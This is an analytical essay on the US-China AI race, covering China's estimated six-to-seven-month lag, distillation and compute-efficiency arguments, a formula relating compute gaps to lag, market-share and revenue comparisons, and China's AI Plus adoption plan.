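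But Epoch AI finds more reasons to expect the opposite. OpenAI and Anthropic run more experiments than DeepSeek and pay early-career researchers about twice as much, even after adjusting for living costs. Google and OpenAI produced most of the field's biggest advances, including the Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. According to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, the Transformer's advantage over the design it replaced grows with model size, so the developers with the most compute gained the most from it.

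Interconnects considers Z.ai far more efficient with compute than OpenAI or Anthropic. But Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish believes his company trains more efficiently than its competitors, according to the Chinese technology site ITHome in *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*. Most developers keep their training figures secret, so outsiders cannot tell who is right. No public evidence supports the idea that Chinese methods are so much better that they make up for a tenfold shortage of compute.

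### Learning from published work, and from success

Methods spread quickly once a developer publishes them. *GLM-5 Scales Up* reports that Z.ai built GLM-5 with a technique from DeepSeek that lets a model focus on the relevant parts of a long text. Publication therefore helps explain why China's methods are not far worse than American ones, but it doesn't give Chinese developers an advantage, because American companies can use the same published techniques.

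Secrecy protects the leader less than one might expect. A small academic team with limited information came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release. Epoch AI compares such cases to the four-minute mile, where the first runner's success showed others that the effort was worthwhile.

OpenAI's o1 did the same for reasoning models, and DeepSeek's R1 followed within months. Epoch AI estimates that R1 needed about a tenth of o1's training compute, though its figure for o1 is a guess. R1 scored 139 on Epoch AI's index, which fell slightly short of the full o1 from December 2024 (about 143) but beat the small o1-mini from September (about 137). DeepSeek therefore had the most valuable new method of the period, even though its model was slightly weaker. The frontier on that index has since risen by 14 points a year,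 compared with 6 for models that do not reason in this way.

A proven method is especially useful to a developer that is short of chips, because the developer can skip many of the experiments that would have failed. It still has to run some experiments to get the method working, and the leader keeps improving while the follower trains a new model.

### Distillation

A developer can also learn from the leader's stronger model by distilling it. It sends that model many questions and tasks, then trains its own model on the answers and, where possible, the reasoning behind them. The leader has already paid for the work of finding those answers.

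DeepSeek tested distillation by training smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen family on R1's outputs. On a mathematics test where R1 scored 97.3 percent, a model with 32 billion parameters scored 94.3 percent and one with only 1.5 billion scored 83.9 percent. On graduate-level science, the 1.5-billion-parameter model scored only 33.8 percent, compared with R1's 71.5 percent. Distillation transfers narrow skills to a small model more easily than it transfers broad knowledge.

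Distillation does not take much data by the standards of AI training. About 4 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) are enough to distil R1, and the Chinese company MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude. Epoch AI concludes from rather patchy evidence that distillation can cut the compute a follower needs severalfold, but probably not tenfold. It considers distillation the most convincing explanation for how developers with little compute keep up.

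American officials think Chinese developers have kept up largely by training their models on the outputs of American ones. On 8 September 2026 the FBI, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused Chinese developers of extracting capabilities from American models. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, had already accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on outputs of Anthropic's Claude Fable. The Decoder sees support for this in Kimi K3's weak hacking results. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so a model trained on Claude's answers would have had few examples to learn from.

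That inference is fairly weak. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 had no special weakness in hacking. CAISI found that it matched an American model from February 2026 in hacking and one from December 2025 overall. A simpler explanation for Kimi K3's results is that American models' hacking ability jumped in April.

Interconnects argues that distillation is not the main reason Chinese models are close behind. GLM-5.3 uses the same pretrained model as GLM-5.2, and Z.ai attributes the whole improvement to further training on more numerous and varied tasks, with more compute. Much of this training is reinforcement learning, which requires simulated workplaces where the model can practise and software to run them in large numbers, and copying another model's answers provides neither. Chinese developers can buy some of what they need, because American data companies reportedly sell them the same practice environments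 that American laboratories use.

ChinaTalk groups distillation, proven methods, purchased data, espionage and gossip under the term "drafting", after the cyclist who saves energy by riding close behind another. It estimates that without these benefits China would be 13 to 14 months behind instead of six to seven. On that estimate, drafting removes about half of the lag, and distillation alone removes less.

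### How long a lag should a tenth of the compute cause?

A simple calculation gives a figure to compare with the measurements. Suppose a model's capability depends on effective compute, which is compute multiplied by the efficiency of the developer's methods. Suppose also that the leader's effective compute grows by a factor of g each year, and that the follower has equally good methods but 1/k of the leader's compute.

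The follower is then where the leader was T years ago, when the leader's effective compute was k times smaller than it is now. Since it grows by g^T in T years, g^T = k, and therefore:

T = ln k / ln g

A follower with a tenth of the leader's compute has k = 10. If efficiency grows sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimate, and neither side adds compute, the lag T is 2.30 / 1.79 years, or about 15 months. If both sides also multiply their compute by four each year, g is 6 × 4 = 24 and the lag falls to about nine months.

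| Follower's compute | Lag if only efficiency grows (g = 6) | Lag if compute also grows fourfold (g = 24) |
|---|---|---|
| 1/5 of the leader's | 11 months | 6 months |
| 1/7 | 13 months | 7 months |
| 1/10 | 15 months | 9 months |
| 1/20 | 20 months | 11 months |

China has roughly one-seventh of American compute. At the faster growth rate, the formula converts that into a lag of seven months, the same as the average Epoch AI measured. The exact match is partly luck, because models are trained by individual companies, and a Chinese developer can be further behind in compute than the national totals suggest, as MiniMax and Z.ai are. For companies with a tenth of the leader's compute or less, the formula gives a lag of nine months or more even at the faster growth rate, longer than the six to seven months that analysts now measure.

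Several assumptions could account for the difference. The formula leaves out distillation and quick releases, both of which shorten the measured lag. It also assumes that each developer puts the same share of its compute into its best model, while American companies have many more users to serve. Other assumptions favor the follower too much. The formula assumes that both sides' compute grows at the same rate, although the American share has been rising, and that a better method is equally useful at every scale.

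At g = 24, saving seven months, as in ChinaTalk's estimate, helps a follower as much as having about six times more compute. This is reasonably close to Epoch AI's view that distillation cuts the compute a follower needs several-fold, though both figures are rough.

The growth rate itself is in dispute. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from MIRI, an institute that studies the risks of advanced AI, estimates that the compute needed to match an existing model fell by a factor of 16 to 60 a year from 2023 to 2025. At those rates, and with no growth in compute, a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute would be seven to ten months behind. A commenter on the LessWrong version of the post objects that the result depends on a few models, such as Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose developers had used a lot of compute to make up for poor methods, which makes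 them easy to match with less compute. The objection is a good one if the aim is to measure progress in the best methods, but followers are sometimes trying to match a leader that used compute inefficiently.

*Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, uses another rule of thumb, that a tenfold advantage in compute is worth a lead of one to two years. The formula gives a lead that long only if compute stops growing or efficiency improves more slowly.

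Because the formula uses a logarithm, the lag grows slowly as the compute gap widens. At g = 24, halving the follower's compute adds less than three months. A shorter lag does not always mean that the follower has come closer in capability. If progress became twice as fast everywhere, a lag of seven months would shrink to three and a half, but the difference in capability would stay the same. Something like this may be happening among the leading developers, since the evaluator METR found that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast in 2026 as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

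### Are compute and skill rival explanations?

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published on 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, writes that progress in algorithms has dominated the growth of capabilities in recent years. This seems to favour methods over computing power. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations, and some with far fewer. Epoch AI's rough estimate for xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, is 5 × 10^26 operations.

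Kaplan also published figures for pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before its later training. ITHome's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* (2026) lists some of his comparisons. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, about 0.904, but o1 scores 142.5 on Anthropic's version of the capability index and GPT-4o scores 127. GPT-4.5 has a much lower loss, 0.876, but scores only 137. The large gain from GPT-4o to o1 must therefore have come after pretraining, mostly from reinforcement learning, which also uses compute.

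Kaplan's claim is about growth over time, while the lag is a difference between two developers at one moment, so better methods can drive most of the progress even when compute decides who is ahead. In the worked example with g = 24, better methods account for 56 percent of the yearly growth, measured in logarithms, which is close to the 60 to 80 percent that *My picture of the present in AI* suggests. But the follower has the same methods as the leader, so its entire lag comes from having less compute.

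Researchers also need compute for the experiments that produce better methods. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) model this by having spending on compute also generate better algorithms. They conclude that if compute grew more slowly, the length of the tasks that AI can complete would too. Their model assumes that software cannot keep improving itself without more compute, so it is not evidence for that assumption. But it shows why adding up separate contributions from compute and algorithms can mislead, because part of the progress credited to algorithms results from earlier spending on compute.

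Skill can substitute for additional compute among developers that already have plenty of it. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 used over seven times the training compute of GPT-5, which came out a month later and scored higher. Even if those rough estimates are off by a factor of two or three, xAI's extra compute did not give it the lead.

For Chinese developers, the two explanations work together. American companies spend heavily on compute to find out what works, and Chinese companies get much of the result a few months later at a fraction of the cost. This can shorten China's lag but cannot put it ahead, because a follower can copy only what others have already done. To take the lead, a Chinese laboratory would need far more compute, or a discovery that was as important as reasoning and that American laboratories could not copy just as quickly.

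## Would winning mean selling AI to most of the world?

A Chinese laboratory could win more customers than its American rivals without ever leading in capability, because many buyers will accept a slightly worse model that is much cheaper. Two White House advisers have defined winning by how widely American technology is used. On 10 June 2025 David Sacks, President Trump's special adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, said he would count it as a win if American technology were "say, 80 percent of global compute" in five years, according to MeriTalk. That September Sriram Krishnan, the White House's senior policy adviser for AI, said that "the metric is market share". Axios' *How the White House defines the AI race with China* reports that he thinks most of the world should use the whole American stack, including chips, models and applications.

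The two men count different things. Krishnan suggested tracking the number of tokens that models process, though Axios points out how hard that would be, especially for Chinese systems. Sacks counts compute, but "American" compute could mean several things:

- **Chips that American companies design.** ChinaTalk's estimates from April 2026 imply that Chinese companies' chips supply only about 4 percent of the world's AI compute. American companies designed nearly all the rest.
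- **Chips in the United States.** The country has received 72 percent of the AI compute supplied since 2022.
- **Chips that American companies own.** Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71 percent at the end of 2025.

Sacks had just been criticising limits on chip exports, so he probably meant American-designed chips. In that case, the United States was almost certainly already above 80 percent when he set that threshold, and his test is about keeping an existing lead.

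### How sales are supposed to become power

Sacks based his reasoning on Silicon Valley, where he said companies win by getting people to adopt their technology. He wanted American technology to become the standard, and thought market share would show whether it had.

Personal computers show how this can work. People bought machines that ran Microsoft's Windows, so programmers wrote software for Windows. That software and its users' habits made Windows the standard. Anyone who wanted to switch had to replace their programs and learn new ones, so Microsoft could count on revenue for decades and spend some of it on the next version.

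For AI, the argument is that the country with the most users attracts the most developers, whose tools and habits become standards. Those standards keep customers paying, and the revenue funds better chips and models. The supplier's government also gains influence, because a country that depends on foreign technology has to worry about losing it. Krishnan accordingly described the goal as national security as well as economic dominance.

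All of this depends on it being hard for customers to switch suppliers. If they can leave easily, a large market share this year is weak evidence of a large share next year. How easily they can leave varies widely between layers of the AI stack.

### Who can switch?

Models are the easiest layer to switch. Many developers use them through OpenRouter, a service that offers models from many companies through one interface, so trying a different model can take as little as changing its name in a program. Journal du Net's *Le tsunami des IA chinoises en graphiques* (2026) tracks a year of OpenRouter's traffic. xAI was the most-used developer from September to November 2025, then dropped out of the top five. DeepSeek fell to seventh place in March 2026 and was first by June.

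OpenRouter's customers are probably more willing to switch than most, because the service is designed for switching between models. A bank that has spent months testing one model will not replace it quickly. But Fortune (2026) reports that Fortune 500 companies, as well as startups, have been quietly adopting Chinese models to control their AI budgets.

Chips are harder to replace because of the software written for them. Nvidia has offered CUDA, a programming platform for its chips, since 2007, and engineers have written a huge amount of code that relies on it. A developer that switches to another company's chips has to adapt that code, find new bugs and recover the lost speed. DeepSeek's failure to train R2 on Huawei chips suggests how hard this can be. It is usually easier to switch chips for running a finished model than for training a new one, because running a model involves less custom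 software.

The largest buyers can afford to switch from Nvidia. Google, for example, uses its own TPU chips. This competition hurts Nvidia but doesn't reduce the American share of the market, because the main alternatives outside China are also American. A government can also force its companies to bear the cost of switching. Axios reports that by September 2025 Beijing had told China's largest technology companies to stop buying Nvidia chips.

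Cloud providers, which rent out computing over the internet, keep customers in more ordinary ways. A company's data is already on the provider's machines, its staff know the provider's tools, and it may have promised to spend a certain amount over several years. AI developers can be tied to a provider even more closely. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (Grogan, 2026) describes how Amazon invested $8 billion in Anthropic, which committed to buying Amazon's Trainium chips and made Amazon its main cloud and training partner.

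But a foreign customer can take only part of the American stack that Krishnan wants to export, running a Chinese model on American chips in an American cloud. In October 2026 Amazon added Z.ai's GLM-5.3 to Bedrock, its service for renting models, and agreed to share the revenue with Z.ai. *国内“AI六小龙”营收合计仅为OpenAI+Anthropic的10%* (张, 2026), a journalist's Chinese-language account of Epoch AI's research on how Chinese AI companies make money, reports the deal.

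### Does AI tend towards monopoly?

Market share would be worth much more if AI were a natural monopoly, a market that one company can serve more cheaply than several can. Economists write the condition as:

C(Q) < C(Q₁) + C(Q₂), where Q = Q₁ + Q₂

C is the cost of producing a given quantity. The inequality means that one company can produce Q for less than two companies could by splitting the production. Railways are the classic example, because a second line between the same two towns doubles the cost of the track without doubling the number of passengers.

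Some legal scholars think AI fits this pattern, because training a model is expensive and each answer afterwards is cheap. They also see a network effect, because more users would give a company more data to improve its models, and better models would attract still more users.

Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, reply that training costs are small compared with the market. They estimate that GPT-5 cost perhaps $1 billion to train, while OpenAI expected over $13 billion of revenue in 2025. More importantly, later developers can match a model for much less. GPT-4 cost more than $100 million to train, and about a year and a half later DeepSeek trained a better model, V3, for just over $5 million. Goldstein and Salib cite an estimate that the cost of training to a given standard halves every eight months. At that rate, a rival could match a model three years later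 for less than a twentieth of the original cost.

They also doubt that user data matters much any more. Developers now improve their models largely through reinforcement learning, which depends more on well-designed practice tasks than on records of what users typed. Google was the obvious candidate for a monopoly in 2017, when it had the money, the data centres and the newly invented Transformer, yet OpenAI and Anthropic overtook it.

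Arbel and Tokson agree, and add that users care about speed, style and reliability as well as intelligence, so several suppliers can survive by being good at different things. They conclude that an American lead in AI is valuable in the same way as a lead in any other competitive industry, but concede that both sides have strong arguments.

One such argument is that the final training run is only part of the cost. DeepSeek's $5 million figure excludes the research behind V3. Goldstein and Salib answer that anyone can now repeat the result without repeating the research, which is true of V3. But a company that wants to keep selling nearly the best models has to pay for new research with every generation, and that remains expensive even when old capabilities are cheap to copy. Developers use more of their compute for experiments than for final runs.

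Customers' behaviour is better evidence that models are not interchangeable. The combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, the most expensive suppliers, rose from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion by August, according to Epoch AI (2026). If models were interchangeable, these companies would be losing customers. Many customers evidently think a model that is several months ahead is worth paying a lot more for. This helps the case for American market share, but it does not show lock-in, because customers who pay for the best model may leave once another company has it.

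Lock-in could still develop as AI agents take on more work. Grogan thinks training large models gives a supplier no lasting protection, but the data it gathers while working for a particular customer might. An agent adapted to a company's procedures and connected to its systems would be harder to replace than a chatbot. The rapid turnover on OpenRouter suggests lock-in has not yet happened on a large scale, at least among software developers.

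Market power can also come from other parts of the AI supply chain, such as chips and cloud computing. *Monopolization in Generative AI Market*, a law review article, examines companies that refuse to supply rivals with compute, sign exclusive deals, or make customers take one product to get another. Goldstein and Salib deliberately leave chips and cloud computing out of their analysis, so they could be right about models even if a few companies control the hardware.

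Competition between companies also doesn't settle which country is winning, since five American companies could undercut one another every month and still hold 90 percent of the world market between them. Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* reports that in August 2025 Sacks welcomed the vigorous competition between five major American companies and said AI had so far avoided a monopoly. But he also said that open models offered 80 to 90 percent of the capability at 10 to 20 percent of the cost, and that China had "gone all-in" on them. If he was right, American companies face a good, cheap substitute, and their hold on customers is less secure than his definition of winning requires.

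### Counting chips, use or money

Who is ahead can depend on whether we count chips or models. Suppose the world has 100 AI chips, each handling the same amount of AI use. American companies made 80 and Chinese companies made 20. All 20 Chinese chips run Chinese models, but so do 30 of the American ones, because their owners have downloaded open-weight Chinese models. American and Chinese models therefore run on 50 chips each.

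Now suppose that the price of Chinese models is a tenth of the American price. If the American price is 1 per unit, American revenue is 50 × 1 = 50 and Chinese revenue is 50 × 0.1 = 5. The American share of revenue is 50 / 55, or about 91 percent.

| What is counted | American share |
|---|---|
| Chips | 80% |
| Use of models | 50% |
| Revenue from models | 91% |

On these invented numbers, Sacks could declare victory, Krishnan's token count would show a tie, and investors would see an American rout.

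The real revenue figures are surprisingly close to the invented ones. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that China's six leading AI companies earn about 10 percent as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. EconoTimes' *ByteDance Leads Six Chinese AI Firms in $11 Billion Annual Revenue Estimate* (2026) gives the totals as $11 billion and $105 billion a year, so the two American companies take about 91 percent of what all eight earn. 张 breaks the figures down:

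| Company | Annualised AI revenue, September 2026 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | $65 billion |
| OpenAI | $40 billion |
| ByteDance | $4 billion |
| Alibaba | $2.4 billion |
| Z.ai | $1.8 billion |
| Moonshot | $1 billion |
| DeepSeek | $1 billion |
| MiniMax | $0.8 billion |

These numbers are rough. Annualised revenue is usually the latest month's revenue multiplied by 12, which can mislead when a company is growing quickly. The research firm Rhodium Group put DeepSeek at only $500 million, according to Exame's *OpenAI e Anthropic faturam 10 vezes mais que todas as IAs chinesas* (2026). The figures for ByteDance and Alibaba mainly cover selling access to models and leave out much of what AI adds to their other businesses. The American figures leave out Google.

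Usage is much harder to measure. The best public data come from OpenRouter, where Chinese models have led almost every day since about 19 March 2026. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter for 30th* (2026) reports that the service handled 210 trillion tokens in the week to 22 November. Six Chinese models among the nine most popular accounted for 111 trillion, so the Chinese share was at least 53 percent. Journal du Net calculates that free Chinese models make up only about 10 percent of traffic, so free offers do not explain this share.

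But OpenRouter is a small and unusual part of the market. Its figures leave out what customers buy directly from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, what they run on their own machines, and consumer apps. The American position looks much stronger in consumer apps. ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users in early 2026. The most popular Chinese apps are ByteDance's Doubao (about 380 million monthly users), Alibaba's Qwen (170 million) and DeepSeek (130 million).

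OpenRouter also misses much of the use of Chinese models, because companies that download an open-weight model can run it without reporting anything. The South China Morning Post reports nearly a billion downloads of Alibaba's Qwen models over three years, more than any other open family. But downloads are a poor measure of use, since one copy may serve a million people while another sits unused. BOFIT (2026), the Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies, notes that Chinese developers made four of the five best open-weight models and that European companies, including Siemens, have been experimenting with Chinese ones. Chinese models probably lead among open-weight models worldwide, but nobody has a reliable figure for their share of all AI use.

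OpenRouter is still useful for comparing usage with spending, because it records both for the same customers. In figures Exame published in September, Chinese models processed 46.4 percent of tokens and American models 35.7 percent. Anthropic's models processed 14.8 percent but received more than half of all spending on the platform.

Prices explain the difference. Dong-Ilbo's *Chinese AI firms challenge U.S. rivals on price* (2026) reports that DeepSeek charges as little as 15 cents per million input tokens, compared with $2 for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and $4 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. The gap is also wide per task, which is a fairer comparison because one model may need far more tokens than another to do the same job. Expansión's *Los modelos chinos de IA generan 10 veces menos ingresos* (2026) cites estimates of 4 to 50 cents per task for Chinese models, $1 to $2 for the better GPT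 models and $2 to $4 for Claude.

### Popular models that earn little

Chinese developers earn so little partly because their prices are low and partly because publishing a model's weights lets other companies sell access to it. On 26 August 2026 Z.ai released GLM-5.3 Flash on OpenRouter at half price and published the weights. A day later, 12 other companies were offering the same model, and by 15 September there were 26, eight of them charging less than Z.ai. Within 20 days Z.ai's share of the model's traffic fell from 88 to 22 percent. Total use of the model rose 17 percent, but Z.ai's own traffic fell 70 percent. 张 reports that DeepSeek receives only about 8 percent of what customers spend on its models.

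Some of the rest goes to American companies. In the invented example, if American cloud providers ran Chinese models on the 30 American chips and kept all the fees, American companies would collect 53 of the 55 units of revenue, or 96 percent. American models would still handle only half of the use.

Chinese developers are trying to get some of this money back. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 requires companies that sell access to models and earn more than $20 million a year to sign a separate commercial agreement. Moonshot has reportedly asked Microsoft, Amazon and Google for up to 30 percent of their revenue from the model. The company may struggle to enforce the licence, because American copyright law generally protects only human work, and a computer produces a model's weights automatically.

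A widely used model can still make money for its developer indirectly. Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, says its open models increase demand for its cloud. Alibaba's revenue from AI cloud and computing services grew 45 percent in a year to $7.1 billion in the second quarter of 2026. Alibaba is the best Chinese example of the mechanism Sacks describes, in which popularity in one layer of the stack brings revenue in another. It works for Alibaba because the company owns a cloud business, while Z.ai and Moonshot have much less to sell alongside their models.

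Revenue matters to the race because it helps pay for the next generation of models. Rhodium Group's *Examining China’s AI Financing* (2026) estimates that Chinese companies will invest $139 billion in AI infrastructure in 2026, compared with about $800 billion in American data centres. It attributes the gap to shortages of both finance and chips. American AI revenue does not yet cover the spending either. Five of the largest American technology companies had combined free cash flow, the money left after running costs and investment, of only $14 billion in the first half of 2026, down from $191 billion in the whole of 2025. They have been borrowing to make up the difference, so a 90 percent share of today's revenue does not guarantee that they can keep spending at this rate.

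An American company that sells access to a closed model can cut a customer off, and Washington can order it to. The developer of an open-weight model cannot take back copies that people have already downloaded, and Grogan argues that governments should prefer open weights for this reason. China's popular open models may earn it goodwill and get software developers around the world used to Chinese tools, but they give it little power to threaten anyone. American market share brings more of that power, which is why European officials worry about depending on American AI.

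### Can selling chips to a rival count as winning?

The United States can raise Sacks's number by selling chips to the Chinese developers it is racing against, because a chip counts as American technology whoever buys it. In the invented example, suppose American companies sell 20 more chips to Chinese laboratories, which use them to run Chinese models. The American share of chips rises from 80 percent to 83 percent (100 of 120), while the American share of use falls from 50 percent to 42 percent (50 of 120). In the extreme case, China could have the most popular and even the best models in the world while the United States won on chips.

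At the event where Krishnan spoke, Anthropic's Dario Amodei objected that selling chips to China, even older ones, defeats the purpose of winning market share for the whole stack, because Chinese developers can use them to improve their models. Krishnan replied that the sales take revenue away from Huawei. Even if they do, the sales gain share in the chip market and lose it in the model market, and the goal of winning "market share" doesn't specify how much of one is worth giving up for the other.

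In the same speech, Sacks said that he did not want advanced semiconductors going to America's adversaries, and that he wanted a large gap in compute between the United States and China. The 80 percent test includes neither condition, so a sale to China improves the score even though it narrows the gap. The administration had to choose between improving the score and preserving the gap when it decided to allow sales of Nvidia's H200. Its policy of taking a cut of Nvidia's revenue from exports to China also fits the test poorly, since the money could have helped Nvidia compete.

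The obvious fix is to count American chips only when they run American models. In the original example, this lowers the American score from 80 percent to 50, and the score falls further whenever the owner of an American chip downloads a Chinese model.

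## Is China trying to win the same race?

Under the second definition, a country wins to the extent that its own companies, hospitals and public offices benefit from AI, whoever built the model. Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, has said that the company's customer service agent relies heavily on Alibaba's Qwen, which he called fast and cheap. That is a small American loss if winning means market share, but a small gain if it means productive use. Both countries can win at productive use, since a more efficient factory in Shenzhen does not make a hospital in Ohio any worse.

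Many specialists think China cares most about the race to put AI to use across its economy and society. Chan (2026) told a US House committee in April that Chinese policymakers are not aiming at AGI. He said they want a general-purpose technology that improves manufacturing, health care, education and government services. Chan added that the United States would hold the decisive advantage if only compute and AGI mattered. He expects the country that best turns AI into broad economic and social gains to win in the long run.

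### The AI Plus plan

The best evidence for Chan's view is a plan known as "AI Plus", which China's State Council (2025) published in August 2025. The plan covers six fields: science and technology, industry, consumption, people's livelihoods, governance and global cooperation. It goes into some detail, with passages on crop breeding, elder care and the bidding for public contracts. It also sets dates:

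| Year | Target |
|---|---|
| 2027 | AI broadly and deeply integrated into the six fields; new smart devices and AI agents at more than 70 percent penetration |
| 2030 | Devices and agents at more than 90 percent; the "intelligent economy" a major source of growth |
| 2035 | China fully in a new stage of "intelligent economy and smart society" |

The plan does not specify whether its percentages refer to people, households or companies, and it combines devices and agents in one figure. The devices include AI-equipped phones, computers, cars and home appliances, so China could make much of the progress toward its targets just by waiting for people to replace their phones. A phone might count the same whether its owner depends on the assistant or never opens it.

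To encourage adoption, the State Council wants pilot centres where companies can try out applications, and rules that tolerate failed trials. It also encourages universities to give students credit for contributing to open-source projects. A later plan, translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls for the deep use of three to five general models in manufacturing. Officials will also select 1,000 benchmark companies for others to learn from.

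AI Plus also supports frontier development, including new chips, very large computing clusters and research on model design. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a staff paper for a commission that advises the US Congress on China, leaves open whether China prefers to concentrate on adoption or has adapted to a shortage of chips. If the shortage is the reason, China might use additional chips for much larger training runs. But China's 2017 plan already stressed the use of AI in industry and public services, five years before the first broad chip controls, so the preference is probably at least partly genuine.

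### Xi's offer to developing countries

China also wants other countries to adopt its AI. On 17 July 2026 Xi Jinping gave the opening speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, his first in the event's nine years. In *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*, Xi (2026) urged governments to support open source and said that AI should be "a symphony of international cooperation" and not one country's solo performance. He promised developing countries 5,000 training places over five years, joint centres for applying AI with six regional groups, and a Chinese weather-warning system for 30 countries.

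The training offer is modest, at 1,000 places a year for most of the world. The new institution behind it, the World AI Cooperation Organization, may matter more. Twenty-nine countries founded it a day before the speech, with headquarters in Shanghai. The members include Russia, Indonesia and Brazil but no major Western democracy. Xi also proposed an open-source AI community for BRICS, a group of emerging economies, at its summit in New Delhi, according to The Daily Jagran (2026).

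China has both generous and self-interested reasons to share its open models. In DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of specialists' reactions to the Shanghai speech, Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China describes the models' popularity as a rare chance to make other countries dependent on Chinese technology. Those countries would be less dependent on an open Chinese model than on a closed American one, but their dependence on China would grow if they then bought Chinese cloud services and chips.

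China's openness may also have limits. Reuters' *Xi pitches China as leader of a new global artificial intelligence order* notes that Beijing was considering restrictions on foreign access to some of its leading models in the same month that Xi praised open source. Schaefer also sees commercial pressure toward less openness, because companies need more revenue as models become more expensive to train.

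### Who uses AI more?

The United States has most of the best models and chips, but Stanford University's AI Index for 2026 ranked it 24th in the world for generative AI use, at 28.3 percent.

Chinese claims of AI adoption are much higher. The Nation (Thailand)'s *Xi unveils four-pillar global AI governance plan* (2026) cites information released before the Shanghai conference that put the adoption rate in major Chinese industries above 80 percent. That figure is not comparable with Stanford's, which covers people's use of tools such as chatbots. An industrial figure may include a factory that uses AI only in a single camera to check for faulty parts, and China had good reason to publicise a high number before its conference.

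A rough comparison of ordinary users suggests a much smaller difference. ByteDance's Doubao has roughly 380 million monthly users, equal to 27 percent of China's 1.4 billion people. The share of people in China who use AI must be somewhat higher, because some use only Doubao's rivals.

All such figures count users, so they are a poor measure of how much people use AI or what they get from it. Somebody who asks a chatbot for one recipe a month counts as much as a programmer who runs several agents all day. Suppose 28 of every 100 workers in one country use AI and save five hours a week each, while 60 of every 100 in another use it and save one hour each. The first country saves 140 hours a week per 100 workers and the second saves 60, but the second would rank far higher. Surveys also tend to miss AI that people use without knowing it, such as the software that plans a delivery driver's route,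 and China's plans emphasize this kind of AI.

Revenue is a partial check on how useful AI is, because few people keep paying for something worthless. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) found that text models and general assistants earn little in China, and that Chinese laboratories increasingly rely on foreign customers for growth. This could mean that Chinese businesses do not yet get much out of AI, or equally that they get it almost free, since competition has pushed prices very low and, as Luong notes, Chinese customers are reluctant to pay for software.

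China's lead looks more solid in physical machines. Kahl and Mitre note that China installs more industrial robots than any other country and has factories that run around the clock without human workers. In November, Xi's *Forging Ahead with Resolve Toward a Bright Future for the Asia-Pacific* (2026) called China a "super-sized innovation testing ground" for farm robots, driverless vehicles and delivery drones. Humanoid robots are still a minor part of this. Graylin estimates that Unitree, one of the leading makers, produced 5,000 to 10,000 full humanoids in 2025, and workers still do about 80 percent of the company's assembly by hand. In autonomous driving technology, however, Chan notes that experts widely regard two American companies, Waymo and Tesla, as the leaders.

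### When is a slightly weaker model good enough?

The economic case for adoption is that a country can save more time by using AI widely than by having the best model. The time an economy saves is roughly the share of work in which people use AI, multiplied by the share of time AI saves on that work. Suppose country A has the best model, which saves 30 percent of the time on a task, but people use it for only 20 percent of all work. Country B's model saves 25 percent, and people use it for 40 percent of all work. Country A then saves about 6 percent of its total working time, and country B saves about 10 percent.

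- Country A saves 0.20 × 0.30 = 6 percent of its working time.
- Country B saves 0.40 × 0.25 = 10 percent.

To catch up without using AI more widely, country A would need a model that saved 50 percent of the time on each task. A lag of six or seven months is unlikely to produce a difference that large in routine work such as summarising documents or answering customers.

Luong adds that using the technology can improve it. When a factory runs an AI system, its machines produce data about real materials and faults, which developers can use to train a better system. The better system then attracts more factories. China lets companies record data as an asset on their balance sheets, which gives them a reason to collect it. Export controls on training chips do little to interrupt this process, though they may limit what developers can build with the data. Graylin thinks that software and training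 are the weak points of Chinese robotics, and that a shortage of compute affects them more than it affects manufacturing.

The multiplication stops working when small differences in quality decide whether a task succeeds. If a job has 20 steps and one mistake ruins the result, a model that gets each step right 99 percent of the time finishes 82 percent of such jobs. A model that is right 95 percent of the time per step finishes only 36 percent. A company might let the first model work with light supervision, but it would need someone to check almost everything the second one did. Such differences become more common as businesses move from chatbots to agents that work for hours.

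Adoption also matters less where a few users can benefit everyone. One laboratory that uses the best model to design a new drug may do more good than a million office workers who use an ordinary one to write emails a little faster. AI research is the extreme case, because a better model helps build the next one.

A country can have both the best model and wide use. American companies can buy the strongest American models for their hardest tasks and download Chinese ones for the rest, as Airbnb did. So if China gets more out of AI, it will have to be because of something other than the models, such as its factories, data or willingness to reorganise work. Health care may be an early example. One Chinese firm told Graylin that it had free access to data covering about 300 million patients a year, and he knows of no similar arrangement in the United States or the European Union.

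### Who tells the story of a race to superintelligence?

If China mainly wants adoption, the story that it is racing the United States to superintelligence needs another explanation. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk and governance at the University of Cambridge, concludes in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* that this story is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors" (quoted in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, 2026). The Wire China's *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence* (2025) says that American companies are racing to AGI but China is not.

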